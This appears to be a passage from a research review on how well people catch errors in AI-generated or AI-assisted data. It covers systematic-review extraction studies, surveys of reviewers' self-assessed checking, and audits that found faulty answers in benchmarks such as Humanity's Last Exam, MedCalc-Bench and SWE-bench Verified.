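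Reviewing emissions figures meets the first condition, because the headings and units in a table indicate which number is right. It usually fails the second, because reviewers rarely get feedback. Without feedback, having reviewed 10,000 records is weak evidence that a reviewer is good at it.

She does see the model's answer, which looks like feedback. If she forms an impression of a record and adjusts it when the model disagrees, she is treating the suggestion as the correct answer. This should teach her something when the model is right, as the rewritten letter did for Lira's participants, but when the model keeps making the same error, she will learn that error, as Vicente and Matute's participants did. No experiment has tested this account directly, but it would explain why exposure to an AI's answers improved judgment in one case and harmed it in the other.

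In a 2026 experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, medical students made simulated diagnoses with AI advice alone, with advice and the AI's confidence, or with advice followed by feedback on whether they and the AI had been right. The students then worked unaided on new cases, some of which depended on a diagnostic sign that the instructions had not mentioned.

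| Unaided accuracy | Advice | Advice and confidence | Advice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that depended on the hidden sign | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Cases that depended on known signs | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| All cases | 65% | 66% | 66% |

Cabitza and Vicente took the first row as evidence that feedback had helped students discover the hidden sign. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues confirmed that the difference was significant but questioned this interpretation. Every case with the hidden sign was positive, so students could also have scored higher on those cases by answering "positive" more readily, without having learned the sign. The lower accuracy on the other cases fits that explanation. Feedback changed how the students judged, but overall accuracy was about the same in all three groups, so it may only have made them quicker to answer "positive". A better test would include negative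 cases that look similar to those with the hidden sign.

Feedback may help more when it comes with an explanation. Dickey and colleagues cite classroom research by Durkin and Rittle-Johnson and by Booth and others on *erroneous examples*, which are worked solutions that contain a mistake. Studying them, usually alongside correct solutions, can improve students' understanding, especially when students are prompted to explain the mistake. Dickey and colleagues suggest having students find the first invalid step, say why it fails, and propose a correction.

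Any wrong record could serve as an erroneous example if the reviewer knew it was wrong. In a lesson, the teacher normally points out which solution contains the mistake. A reviewer who misses an error takes it as another example of a correct answer, so she may be misled by the errors that could teach her most.

Planted errors can avoid this problem, because the researcher who plants them knows the correct values. After the reviewer has judged a planted error, the software could show her the correct value beside the wrong one and prompt her to name the rule that the wrong one breaks. For the emissions data, the best errors to plant would be values that violate an accounting rule, since most of Beck and colleagues' participants missed these. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves a reviewer's unaided judgment.

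### Changing standards

Reviewing can also change what a person counts as a correct answer. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They observed nine professionals using a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but revised them as they graded. Some added a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of failure, and others reinterpreted a criterion to fit what the model tended to produce.

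The first kind of change can improve a reviewer's judgment. Suppose she is sorting interview quotes about vaccines and has a category called "basing decisions on data". After reviewing 50 suggestions, she realizes that the category mixes people who read trial results with people who watched local case numbers, and she splits it in two. She might never have noticed this without a variety of labelled quotes to compare.

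The second kind resembles what happened with the tissue samples. If the model applies the category to any quote that mentions a number, the reviewer may reject the first few of these labels, hesitate over the next few, and accept the rest. By the end, she might apply the looser definition even to quotes that come without a suggestion. The tissue task had a fixed rule, so Vicente and Matute could count this as error. With interview quotes, the reviewer may believe she now understands the category better, and no one can tell from the labels alone whether she is right.

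In either case, she judges the first and last records by different standards. If she reviews interviews in the order they took place, a change in her standards will look like a change in what people said. Shuffling the records prevents this false trend, although it leaves the labels inconsistent. To detect the drift, a researcher can repeat some early records near the end, without showing the reviewer her first verdicts, and count how many verdicts change.

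A reviewer whose verdicts have changed should discuss her rule with colleagues. If she can state her new rule and defend it to a colleague who has not seen the suggestions, it belongs in the codebook, and she should recheck the records she judged by the old one. If she can't say why she now accepts a label she used to reject, she may simply have grown used to the model's answers.

Criteria drift also complicates the usual advice to write the codebook first and then keep to it. If people work out what they want partly by looking at outputs, a codebook written beforehand will have gaps. A researcher could use an initial batch of suggestions to settle the rules, freeze the rules, and then have people who saw none of those suggestions label the test sample. The model may still have influenced the rules, but colleagues can dispute them because they are written down.

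## Field comparisons and surveys of people who review AI output

Most experiments on review use short tasks whose results nobody needs. Researchers preparing a *systematic review*, which gathers the studies on a question and combines their results, check data for weeks and then publish conclusions based on them. For each study, someone copies details such as the number of patients, their ages and the outcomes into a table. This step, called *data extraction*, is much like the emissions task, with journal articles in place of company reports.

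### Six working systematic reviews

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two methods of extracting data in six ongoing systematic reviews. The reviews covered topics from hospital infections to bereavement care and supplied 63 studies with 9,341 items of data. In one method, people extracted every item as usual. In the other, one of three versions of Claude (2.1, 3.0 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the items in place of one person, and a human reviewer then verified them. Adjudicators compared the two sets of data without knowing which method had produced which.

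Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, a talk on the same study, breaks the errors down by type:

| | AI extraction verified by a person | Human-only extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct items | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Invented data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
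| Major errors of any type | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The two methods produced about the same number of major errors, meaning errors that could lead to a wrong conclusion if left uncorrected.

The two-point difference in accuracy amounts to about 190 items. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (90.4% to 91.6% for the verified AI extraction, 88.3% to 89.6% for the human-only one), but they are as narrow as they would be if all 9,341 items were independent. The items aren't independent, because each study supplied about 150 of them on average and one confusing article can cause many errors at once. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, and it is safer to conclude that the two methods were about equally accurate than that the AI-assisted one was better.

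The median saving of 41 minutes per study is substantial, although Gartlehner and colleagues found it hard to track time consistently. But in the systematic review on pain relief after chest surgery, the median time rose from 60 minutes to 85 with the AI.

The reviewers had the articles to check against but still left invented data in about 75 items. Misplaced, miscalculated and invented data together made up 3.3% of the items in the AI-assisted tables, so the study's positive predictive value of 99.2% must leave out some of the wrong entries.

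### Why review looks better here than in the laboratory

Part of the explanation is that Gartlehner and colleagues compared reviewed extraction with human-only extraction, which also contains many mistakes. In older studies that Gartlehner cites, error rates were 34% to 36% when one person extracted the data, 16% to 24% when a second person verified the first one's work, and 14% to 16% when two people extracted independently. A reviewed dataset can easily be more accurate than a human-only one and still be less accurate than the model's unreviewed answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern on average where the AI was better than people.

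The working conditions were also favourable. Unlike radiologists reading a scan, the reviewers could look up an answer in the article. They were working on real systematic reviews, where a missed error could end up in a publication, rather than being paid a few pounds to check ten tables online.

The model's errors were probably also rarer than in Beck's and Dong's experiments, where at least a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, reviewed tests of models extracting data without human help and found error rates between 4% and 31%, with a median of 14%. With so few errors, the tables could be fairly accurate after review even if the reviewers caught as small a share of them as participants did in the laboratory.

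### How many of the model's errors the reviewers caught

Because Gartlehner and colleagues compared finished tables, their result doesn't show how many of Claude's errors the reviewers caught. That depends on how many there were to begin with. The 9.0% that remained would mean very different things across the range that Clark and colleagues found:

| Wrong before review | What an error rate of 9.0% after review would imply |
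|---|---|
| 4% | The reviewers added more errors than they removed, and spoiled at least 5% of the correct items |
| 14% | The reviewers removed 36% of the errors, after subtracting any they added |
| 31% | The reviewers removed 71% of the errors, after subtracting any they added |

Unlike in the first case, the reviewers probably did improve Claude's work, but how much is unknown. In an earlier test by Gartlehner and colleagues, Claude alone got 154 of 160 items right, but that test covered ten open-access articles with 16 items each. The six systematic reviews asked for far more from each article, and people working without AI got 11% of those items wrong, so Claude probably made many more errors on them than in the earlier test.

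The study may also have missed errors that both methods shared. Its preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, describes the reference standard as "enhanced human data extraction". The adjudicators rechecked the article when the two methods' results differed, which happened for about 23% of the items. If a misleading table heading led Claude, its reviewer and the human-only team to the same wrong number, the study would have counted that number as correct. Both accuracy figures are therefore probably somewhat too high.

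A newer study could come closer to measuring a catch rate. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), a study plan published in June, describes a similar comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 trials in children's medicine. The researchers will keep the model's output from before the human check, mainly to test whether the model can correct itself, but they plan to assess errors only where the two teams' final answers differ.

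If the researchers examined only the items where the reviewer's final answer differed from the human-only team's, they would miss most of the reviewer's successes. Suppose the model extracts 48 patients, the reviewer corrects the number to 84, and the human-only team also enters 84. The final answers match, so nobody counts the error she caught. If the researchers also checked every item the reviewer had changed, they could count both the errors she fixed and the ones she introduced. They would still need to check a separate random sample to find errors that she and the model shared with the human-only team.

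### Other results on data extraction

*Human Versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews*, by Mishra, Vats and Wang, covers evaluations published since January 2025. A search in May 2026 found only seven that met the inclusion criteria. Accuracy was generally high but fell to between 37% and 67% in some tasks with regulatory documents and clinical trials. The summary has only one comparison of reviewed AI output (91.0% accuracy) with human-only extraction (89.0%), and these figures are the same as those in Gartlehner's study.

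A very small randomized trial has since added a second comparison. Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, asked four physicians and a pharmacist in Japan to fill in forms about articles on mpox, an infectious disease. They had a summary by OpenAI's o3 model for some articles and worked only from the article for others. They took 7.9 minutes less with the summary, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 minutes more to 17.3 minutes less.

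A specialist who didn't know which forms had involved AI judged all the forms in both conditions to be accurate. Only nine forms had involved AI, so the true share of AI-assisted forms with errors could still be as high as 28%. The specialist also judged whether each summary captured the article's meaning, which is a much easier standard to meet than getting every number right.

Human review can take up most of the time spent on AI-assisted data extraction, even when using the AI saves time overall. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, the model took about 27 seconds per study. Extraction and human review together took just under 14 minutes, 22 minutes less than people needed without the model. A faster model would save little additional time, so a research group that wants to work faster may be tempted to shorten the review.

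None of these studies reports accuracy on the same items for the model alone, people alone, and the model with review. Studies of the model's own output can still indicate where review is most needed. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude extracted 95% of 1,873 items correctly without review, but only 78% of the items describing patients at the start of a trial. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, 13% of the AI's extractions were incorrect on average, compared with 25% of those about costs.

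These differences affect whether review is worthwhile. The reviewer described earlier catches 60% of errors and repairs nine in ten of those. She also flags 5% of correct values and restores four in five of them. She would reduce a 13% error rate to about 7%, but a 2% error rate only to about 1.9%. It would make sense for her to check the cost data closely and spend less time on values that the model almost always gets right.

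### Missing data

In Gartlehner's study, missed data made up about three-fifths of the errors that remained after review. The laboratory experiments provide little evidence about such errors, because participants usually receive a suggestion to check.

Models seem especially prone to omissions. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, tested three models on 58 clinical trials. The models usually extracted data correctly but left out a lot. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a larger evaluation with 51,352 data points, in which AI working under expert oversight had a median accuracy of 100% but a median completeness of 92%. A reviewer who only compared the extracted values with the articles would be looking for wrong values, which were less common than missing ones.

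The AI's output in that evaluation was less complete for studies with many subgroups, dense data or findings that were not statistically significant. Missing non-significant findings are worrying because their absence could bias the conclusions. If a model extracts the clear benefits of a drug but skips the outcomes on which the drug made no difference, the combined results will make the drug look better than it is, even if every number in the table is correct.

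People can find omissions when they look for them, as the survey staff who checked housing lists did. A reviewer could do the same by reading the article and listing its results before she sees which ones the model found. Better instructions to the model also help. Li and colleagues wrote prompts for each medical field, which increased the share of relevant data that the models found by up to 15%.

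Another option is to use the model as a second extractor instead of having a person check its work. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose that one person and an AI tool each extract the data, and that a second person then compares the two versions and settles the differences. This resembles the double entry that worked so well for Barchard and Pace's students. The first person's judgment stays independent of the AI's, and the comparison shows any item that the person found but the AI missed. The two tools they tested scored between 89% and 92% for precision, recall and F1, but invented seven pieces of data, 4% of the total. A person working independently is unlikely to invent the same data.

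Gartlehner's figures suggest that this could work well. The two methods disagreed on 23% of the items, which would include any error made by only one method. But the person settling the differences needs to check each one against the article, or she may choose the answer that looks more plausible.

### How much people report checking

Field comparisons record what ends up in the table but not how the reviewers worked, which researchers can ask about in surveys. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks they had done with it and said, for each task, whether they had thought critically and how much effort this took compared with working without AI.

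Participants reported critical thinking for 555 of the tasks, or 59%, and generally felt that such thinking took less effort with AI. In their written answers, 114 people described comparing AI output with outside sources, and 23 described checking sources that the AI itself had cited. These counts include only people who mentioned these checks, so more may have done them. But the researchers had explained critical thinking to everyone with examples such as verifying the accuracy of code, which may have encouraged people to report it.

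People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Similarly, Beck and colleagues found that people with less favourable views of AI caught more errors. But checking less may be reasonable when the AI has always done an easy task well, and survey answers don't show whether someone's trust was justified or careless.

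The reasons people gave for not thinking critically are probably familiar to many data reviewers. Some had too little time or did not see it as part of their job. Others hadn't considered that it might be necessary, or knew too little about the subject to improve the AI's answer. Only those who knew too little would need a more knowledgeable colleague. A research group could help the others by setting aside time for checking and making clear who is responsible for it.

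Lee and colleagues note that a person who uses an AI's output unchanged may have considered it carefully first. Review logs don't record that thinking. Researchers can ask about it in a survey, but the answers are useful only if people know and report what they did.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and academic staff at a German university in three rounds, with 21 to 36 people per round. Each round included four mathematical problems. Those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought its solution was right and whether they could prove it.

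On the most complex problem, 48% of the answers were correct, but people's belief that their answers were correct was about 35 percentage points higher. Fewer people thought they could prove the solution than thought it was right, so some apparently trusted answers they knew they couldn't verify. The sample was tiny, and only ChatGPT users rated their belief, so the gap may partly come from comparing different people. Neither survey asked about checking hundreds of records for a dataset, and evidence on how thoroughly researchers do that seems to be lacking.

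### Felt and measured performance

Comparing people's estimates of their performance with their actual scores shows how far to trust self-reports. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. Each problem appeared beside a ChatGPT window, and participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message before answering. Afterwards, they estimated how many problems they had solved.

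People who used AI averaged about 13 correct answers, three more than people in an earlier study who had worked without it. They were right that the AI was useful, but they thought they had solved about 17.

A second experiment with 452 people included a group without AI and offered extra pay for accurate self-estimates. The results were similar, so a lack of incentive to estimate carefully doesn't fully explain the overestimation in the first experiment. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news article about the research, reports that most participants rarely sent more than one message per problem. Many copied the question into ChatGPT and accepted the answer without checking it.

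In Fernandes's study, people who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. If the same is true of data review, a researcher who builds language models may judge her own checking less accurately than a colleague who has never used one. This is an extrapolation, because the participants solved problems with AI help and had no source document to check their answers against. A reviewer who finds the right cell in a table has better reason to feel sure, but like the participants, she usually gets no feedback that would correct her impression of how well she did.

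Schroeder's annotators were also more confident with AI suggestions but did not understand the task measurably better. Vicente and Matute's participants estimated the AI's error rate well and still followed its mistakes, so a realistic view of the AI isn't enough to protect a reviewer's judgment. A reviewer may be right that the model is wrong about 5% of the time and still overestimate how many of its errors she has caught.

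Self-reports about lasting effects are also doubtful. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model later did worse on an exam without it, and did not recognize that they had. People who practise with help tend to overestimate how well they understand the material. But in that paper's own experiment with 704 people, participants slightly underestimated their test scores, and those who had used AI did not differ significantly from those who hadn't.

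A researcher can test which pattern applies to her reviewers by planting known errors in a batch and asking each reviewer afterwards what share of the wrong records they think they caught. If a reviewer estimates 90% but caught 60% of the planted errors, the researcher shouldn't rely on that reviewer's impression that the rest of the dataset is clean.

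## Audits of datasets released as human-validated

Research groups usually say when people have checked a dataset they publish. If someone else later audits the same records, most of the errors they find will be ones the first reviewers let through. Many of these audits cover *benchmarks*, the sets of test questions developers use to score AI models. A wrong answer in a benchmark counts against every model that gets the question right, so developers have a reason to look for these errors.

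### Test questions written by a model

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions that test AI systems for risky tendencies, such as a desire for power or wealth. People wrote roughly a third of the questions, and language models wrote the rest, which crowdworkers spot-checked. Each question has a key marking the answer that shows the tendency.

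*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a post from a 2024 training programme for AI safety researchers, describes the faults that remained. A few answer options contained notes such as "PICK THIS" that revealed the answer. Some records had answer options but no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. In the categories on power and wealth, the whole answer key was reversed, so that a cautious answer counted as power-seeking.

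The model Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. If the 88% figure comes from the backwards answer key, the true figure would be 12%, and the gap would be much smaller. Across all 16 categories, Haiku's answers differed by an average of 23 percentage points between the two sets. Such gaps don't show which set is flawed. They shrank to two or three points when the critics had a newer model write new questions on the same topics as the human-written ones, so differences in topic probably explain part of them.

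Spot-checking is poorly suited to finding several of these faults. A worker who sees one question at a time can't notice that it appears ten times. A small sample can also easily miss rare faults. If one question in 500 contained a hint, a check of 100 questions would have only an 18% chance of including one. The backwards key is harder to explain, because a worker who saw the key should have noticed the error on the first question. The error may have entered the files after the check.

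Simple software could have found the duplicates and the missing questions. The critics also generated replacement questions, had another model score them, and discarded any that scored below 7 out of 10. But the same scoring model had given the original model-written questions an average of 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2, so a set of questions can have a high average score and still contain serious faults.

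### Medical scores worked out by a model

*MedCalc-Bench* (2024) tests whether language models can calculate medical scores from a patient's notes, such as those doctors use to decide whom to admit to hospital. Its makers described it as having "over 1000 manually reviewed instances". The notes came from real patients, but to produce the answers, GPT-3.5 matched each note with a suitable score, GPT-4 extracted the relevant values, and a script combined them.

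Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, re-checked the 1,047 test records. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro calculate each score five times without seeing the original answer, and generally kept a new answer only if at least four runs agreed. For 286 records (27%), the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, or Gemini concluded that the score could not be calculated from the note. Three physicians then worked out the scores for 50 of the most disputed records, in most cases without seeing either answer. They agreed with the original answer on 10 records and with Gemini's on 37.

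Ye and colleagues picked records on which the two answers were far apart, so the physicians' results don't mean that only 20% of all the original answers were right. If the originals were right in 20% of the 286 disputed records, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. There could be more errors among the 160 records on which Gemini's runs disagreed, and among those where Gemini repeated GPT-4's mistake.

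A reviewer's chance of catching these errors depended on what she was checking. In one record, GPT-4 had apparently extracted the haemoglobin value as the albumin value, which she would notice by comparing the extracted values with the note. In another, the script for a scale of consciousness counted one item twice. The extracted values could all be right despite that error, so she would have to check the calculation too. The question in a third record called for a correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. She would catch that error only by considering whether the question made sense.

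The MedCalc-Bench team began releasing updated versions while Ye and colleagues were finishing their paper. Until then, developers had been scoring models against the faulty answers. On the records with new answers, four recent models scored 63% to 69% against the original answers and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones. Physicians had checked only 50 of the new answers, so some of that gain may reflect tendencies that Gemini shares with the other models.

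### Why a realistic record can still be wrong

A model sometimes generates the patient's details as well as the answer. Makers of such records may ask clinicians to tell them from real ones, and treat a score near 50% as a sign of quality. But that score shows only that the clinicians couldn't tell the difference. An invented note can read like a real one and still contain the wrong dose for the patient's weight or a diagnosis that doesn't fit the symptoms. Real notes also contain mistakes, so a mistake doesn't show that a note is invented.

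Careless checking also makes the dataset look better on this test. A clinician who skims the notes and guesses will be right about half the time, which is the result the makers hope for. Suppose she sees 50 real notes and 50 invented ones, and she always recognizes ten of the invented ones because they contain an obvious blunder. If she guesses on the other 90, she will get about 55 right. That isn't significantly better than chance, so the dataset would pass even though a fifth of the invented notes contain such a blunder.

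Reviewers who read notes one at a time also can't tell whether the collection as a whole is right. If a model makes nine in ten of its heart attack patients men, every note may be plausible, but the dataset will mislead anyone who uses it to study heart attacks in women. To check whether the notes are correct, clinicians need to work out the diagnosis or dose themselves, as Ye's physicians did with the disputed scores. Someone also needs to compare the dataset's totals with figures from real patients.

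### Questions written and checked by experts

Two well-known benchmarks are useful here, although people rather than AI wrote their questions or tasks. Experts checked both, and later audits still found many errors.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of very hard questions written by specialists in dozens of subjects. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the experts who checked the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to verify the answer fully. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers.

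HLE's makers responded by revising their paper. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a post on the audit, reports that their own check found an error rate of 18%. The post also quotes a rise from 18% to 25% on a health-focused subset when experts' disagreements were counted differently. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

FutureHouse blamed the incentives used to build the benchmark. HLE was designed to collect questions that the leading models of the time failed, and a good model will appear to fail a question whose answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, and models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, the benchmark would keep 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, so about 21% of its questions would have wrong keys. The same would happen to a researcher who generates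 thousands of questions with one model and keeps only those that another model gets wrong.

Two later papers looked at HLE's physics questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had a wrong or physically impossible answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a check of 202 questions that found the benchmark at fault in 86.

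Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in the final version. Outside experts assessed each question, answer and worked solution, models made eight attempts at each question, and experts at the Chinese company Alibaba made the final decisions. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. In one repaired medical question, the original answer placed the damage causing an eye-movement disorder in the wrong part of the brain.

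The 1,143 repairs overstate the number of wrong answers, because some changed only the worked solution. A better estimate comes from the models' accuracy, which rose by about 30 to 40 points on items whose question or answer had changed, but only about 8 to 12 points on the full set. If scores on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up roughly a quarter of the text-only questions.

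| Audit | HLE questions examined | Share judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | 29% |
| HLE's makers | Health-focused subset | 18% or 25% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16% |
| *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* | 202 in physics | 43% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | Roughly 25%, estimated from models' scores |

The audits covered different questions and probably used different standards for a fault, which may explain much of the spread. Zhai and colleagues treat the higher scores as a sign that their repairs were right, but the new key may lean towards answers that models tend to give, because models had proposed some of the repairs and the repairers could consult models' earlier answers. More than a quarter of the questions remained uncertain even after this work, which suggests that a few minutes per question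 could not have been enough.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, had a more thorough check. Each task pairs a programmer's description of a fault with automatic tests that a correct fix should pass. Three expert software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI published 500 of them in 2024 as the verified set.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any fault they found. In 59.4% of the tasks, the tests or the description had a serious fault. For example, one set of tests required a function name, `get_annotation`, that the description didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

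The original reviewers had a hard job because noticing that a test is too strict requires imagining a correct solution that the test would reject. By the time of the audit, models had written many such solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, partly because of the faulty tests and partly because models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training.

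### When the model knows more than the reviewer

In these audits, people often found errors because a model's answer differed from the official one. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened with its own benchmark of 50 unpublished research calculations. Theoretical physicists supplied both the problems and the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web access and software tools, answered 49 correctly.

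Astra's score was lower at first because several more of its answers didn't match the experts'. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions and corrected them. Astra's answer was right in every one of these cases, so it made one error, fewer than the original answer key contained.

If Astra's 50 answers were records and a reviewer had changed every one that differed from the experts' solutions, she would have corrected at most one error and made several right answers wrong.

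*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* shows the same problem on a larger scale. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 502 questions from four physics benchmarks, and experts re-examined the 250 answers marked wrong. The benchmark was at fault in 143 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 95, and the model had made a mistake in only 12. A reviewer who flagged the same 250 answers as the model's mistakes would have been wrong about 95% of them.

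When a reviewer disagrees with a strong model, she should question her own answer as much as the model's. Chandra and colleagues asked the experts to rework the disputed problems before deciding who was right. Reworking only the disputed records limits the extra work, but it can't reveal an error that the expert and the model share. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes shared errors more likely.

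This approach also requires a reviewer who can follow the calculation. The experts in *TheoPhysEval* could find their own mistakes once they knew where to look. A reviewer who can't follow the calculation faces what Bainbridge called an impossible task.

### What makers check when they audit their own data

Some makers audit their own datasets and find almost nothing wrong, but these results are informative only if the reader knows what the audit covered. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, reports that 149 of 150 sampled items passed an audit. The six annotators checked only whether each text followed the intended design. They assumed the source facts were right, so an item built on a wrong fact could pass. The makers left the one faulty item in place so that the models' recorded answers would still match the released version.

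The sample was also uneven. Two groups of questions make up 400 of the 959 items but only 30 of the 150 audited. All 30 passed, but that is compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5% in those groups.

*VeRA* (2026) describes a more informative audit. VeRA uses small programs to generate new versions of competition mathematics problems and their answers. Experts checked 220 new problems, and all passed. They also checked 2,299 problems intended to be harder, of which 1,733 passed at first and another 454 passed after repair. The experts initially rejected about a quarter of these, so they were evidently willing to reject faulty problems, which makes the perfect score for the other 220 more believable.

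VeRA also draws a limited conclusion from its 220 correct problems. Eleven only restated existing problems. If the other 209 were independent, the true error rate could be at most 1.4% with 95% confidence. But several problems often come from the same program, so one mistake in that program could make them all wrong. Counting each family of problems once leaves 149 independent cases and raises the limit to 2.0%. A similar correction makes sense for any dataset in which a model applied one prompt to many similar documents.

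### A documented procedure for emissions figures

The emissions data behind Beck and colleagues' reviewing experiment are an example of how describing a procedure can help a later auditor. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes how a team built a gold standard of carbon dioxide figures from company reports. A language model extracted values from the PDFs, and non-specialists decided which values to use. Beck concludes that this can substantially reduce the need for specialists, even in such a technical field.

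Participants in the experiment missed most of the values that broke an accounting rule, so someone auditing these figures can begin with the values that depend on such a rule, which deserve the closest look. An auditor told only that the figures were "manually reviewed" would not know where to begin. Keeping the model's original value, each person's decision and the page of the report would help an auditor even more.

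Documentation doesn't make the figures correct. Any of the model's mistakes that the adjudicators missed are now part of the gold standard.

### Which records get a second look

The error rates from these audits are probably higher than typical, because people tend to audit datasets that already look suspicious. FutureHouse began its audit after finding HLE's questions puzzling. Teams that find few errors may also be less likely to publish.

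Auditors also often choose suspicious records within a dataset. OpenAI examined only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 struggled with, and found faults in about 82 of them, or 59%. If the other 362 tasks were sound, 16% of the whole dataset would be faulty. The true figure may well be closer to 16% than to 59%, since tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, which makes those tasks likely to be audited. But an audit of failures would miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because they make tasks look easy.

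Disagreement between a model and the official answer can help identify flawed questions, but it may miss many of them. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews a test by Gérard and colleagues on clinical pharmacology questions, which flagged a question if two models gave the same answer and it differed from the official one. This rule flagged 35% of the flawed questions and 7% of the sound ones. An audit that examined only the flagged questions would have missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed ones, and almost half of the questions it examined would have been sound.

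Asking a model to look for flaws directly may not work much better. In a dental study that Moore and Diana also cover, GPT-4 found 12 of the 44 flaws that two experts had identified. It caught all seven duplicates but only one of 23 off-topic questions. Newer models may do better, but this result is a reason to test an automatic auditor on known flaws before relying on it.

To estimate a dataset's overall error rate, a researcher needs a random sample of records and checkers who work out the answers without seeing the released ones. If she sampled 150 records and all were correct, she could be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of the dataset was wrong, provided that the errors were independent and the checkers made no mistakes. She can also examine suspicious records to find more errors to fix, but she should report those results separately.

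## Using reviewed synthetic data in estimates and in training

Suppose an audit finds that 8% of the labels in a reviewed dataset are still wrong. A researcher can't tell from that figure alone whether she can use the data, because random errors and errors that share a cause affect her results very differently.

### What the remaining errors do to a result

If 30% of posts in one online forum and 20% in another are hateful, and a random 8% of both hateful and non-hateful posts are mislabeled, the measured rates will be about 33% and 25%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.4, so the researcher underestimates it but correctly identifies which forum has the higher rate. With numerical data such as emissions figures, random errors tend to cancel out in an average, though they make correlations with other variables look weaker.

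Now suppose that 20% of posts are hateful in both forums, but users of the second forum often use slang that the model mislabels as hateful. After review, 5% of the harmless posts in the first forum and 15% in the second still carry a false "hateful" label. The overall error rate is again 8%, but the share of posts labelled hateful is now 24% in the first forum and 32% in the second, even though the true shares are equal. With 1,000 posts from each forum, the margin of error on this difference is about 4 points. With 100,000 from each, it is about 0.4 points, so collecting more posts makes the researcher more confident in the false difference without reducing it.

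Confidence intervals can be unreliable even when labels are highly accurate. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a study with labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time, instead of the expected 95%.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, most often by missing a real effect. Newer models should do better, but the task explained more of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion than labelling accuracy did. The risk was highest for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, where nearly 70% of conclusions were wrong.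 Agreement among human annotators on a task did not predict the risk.

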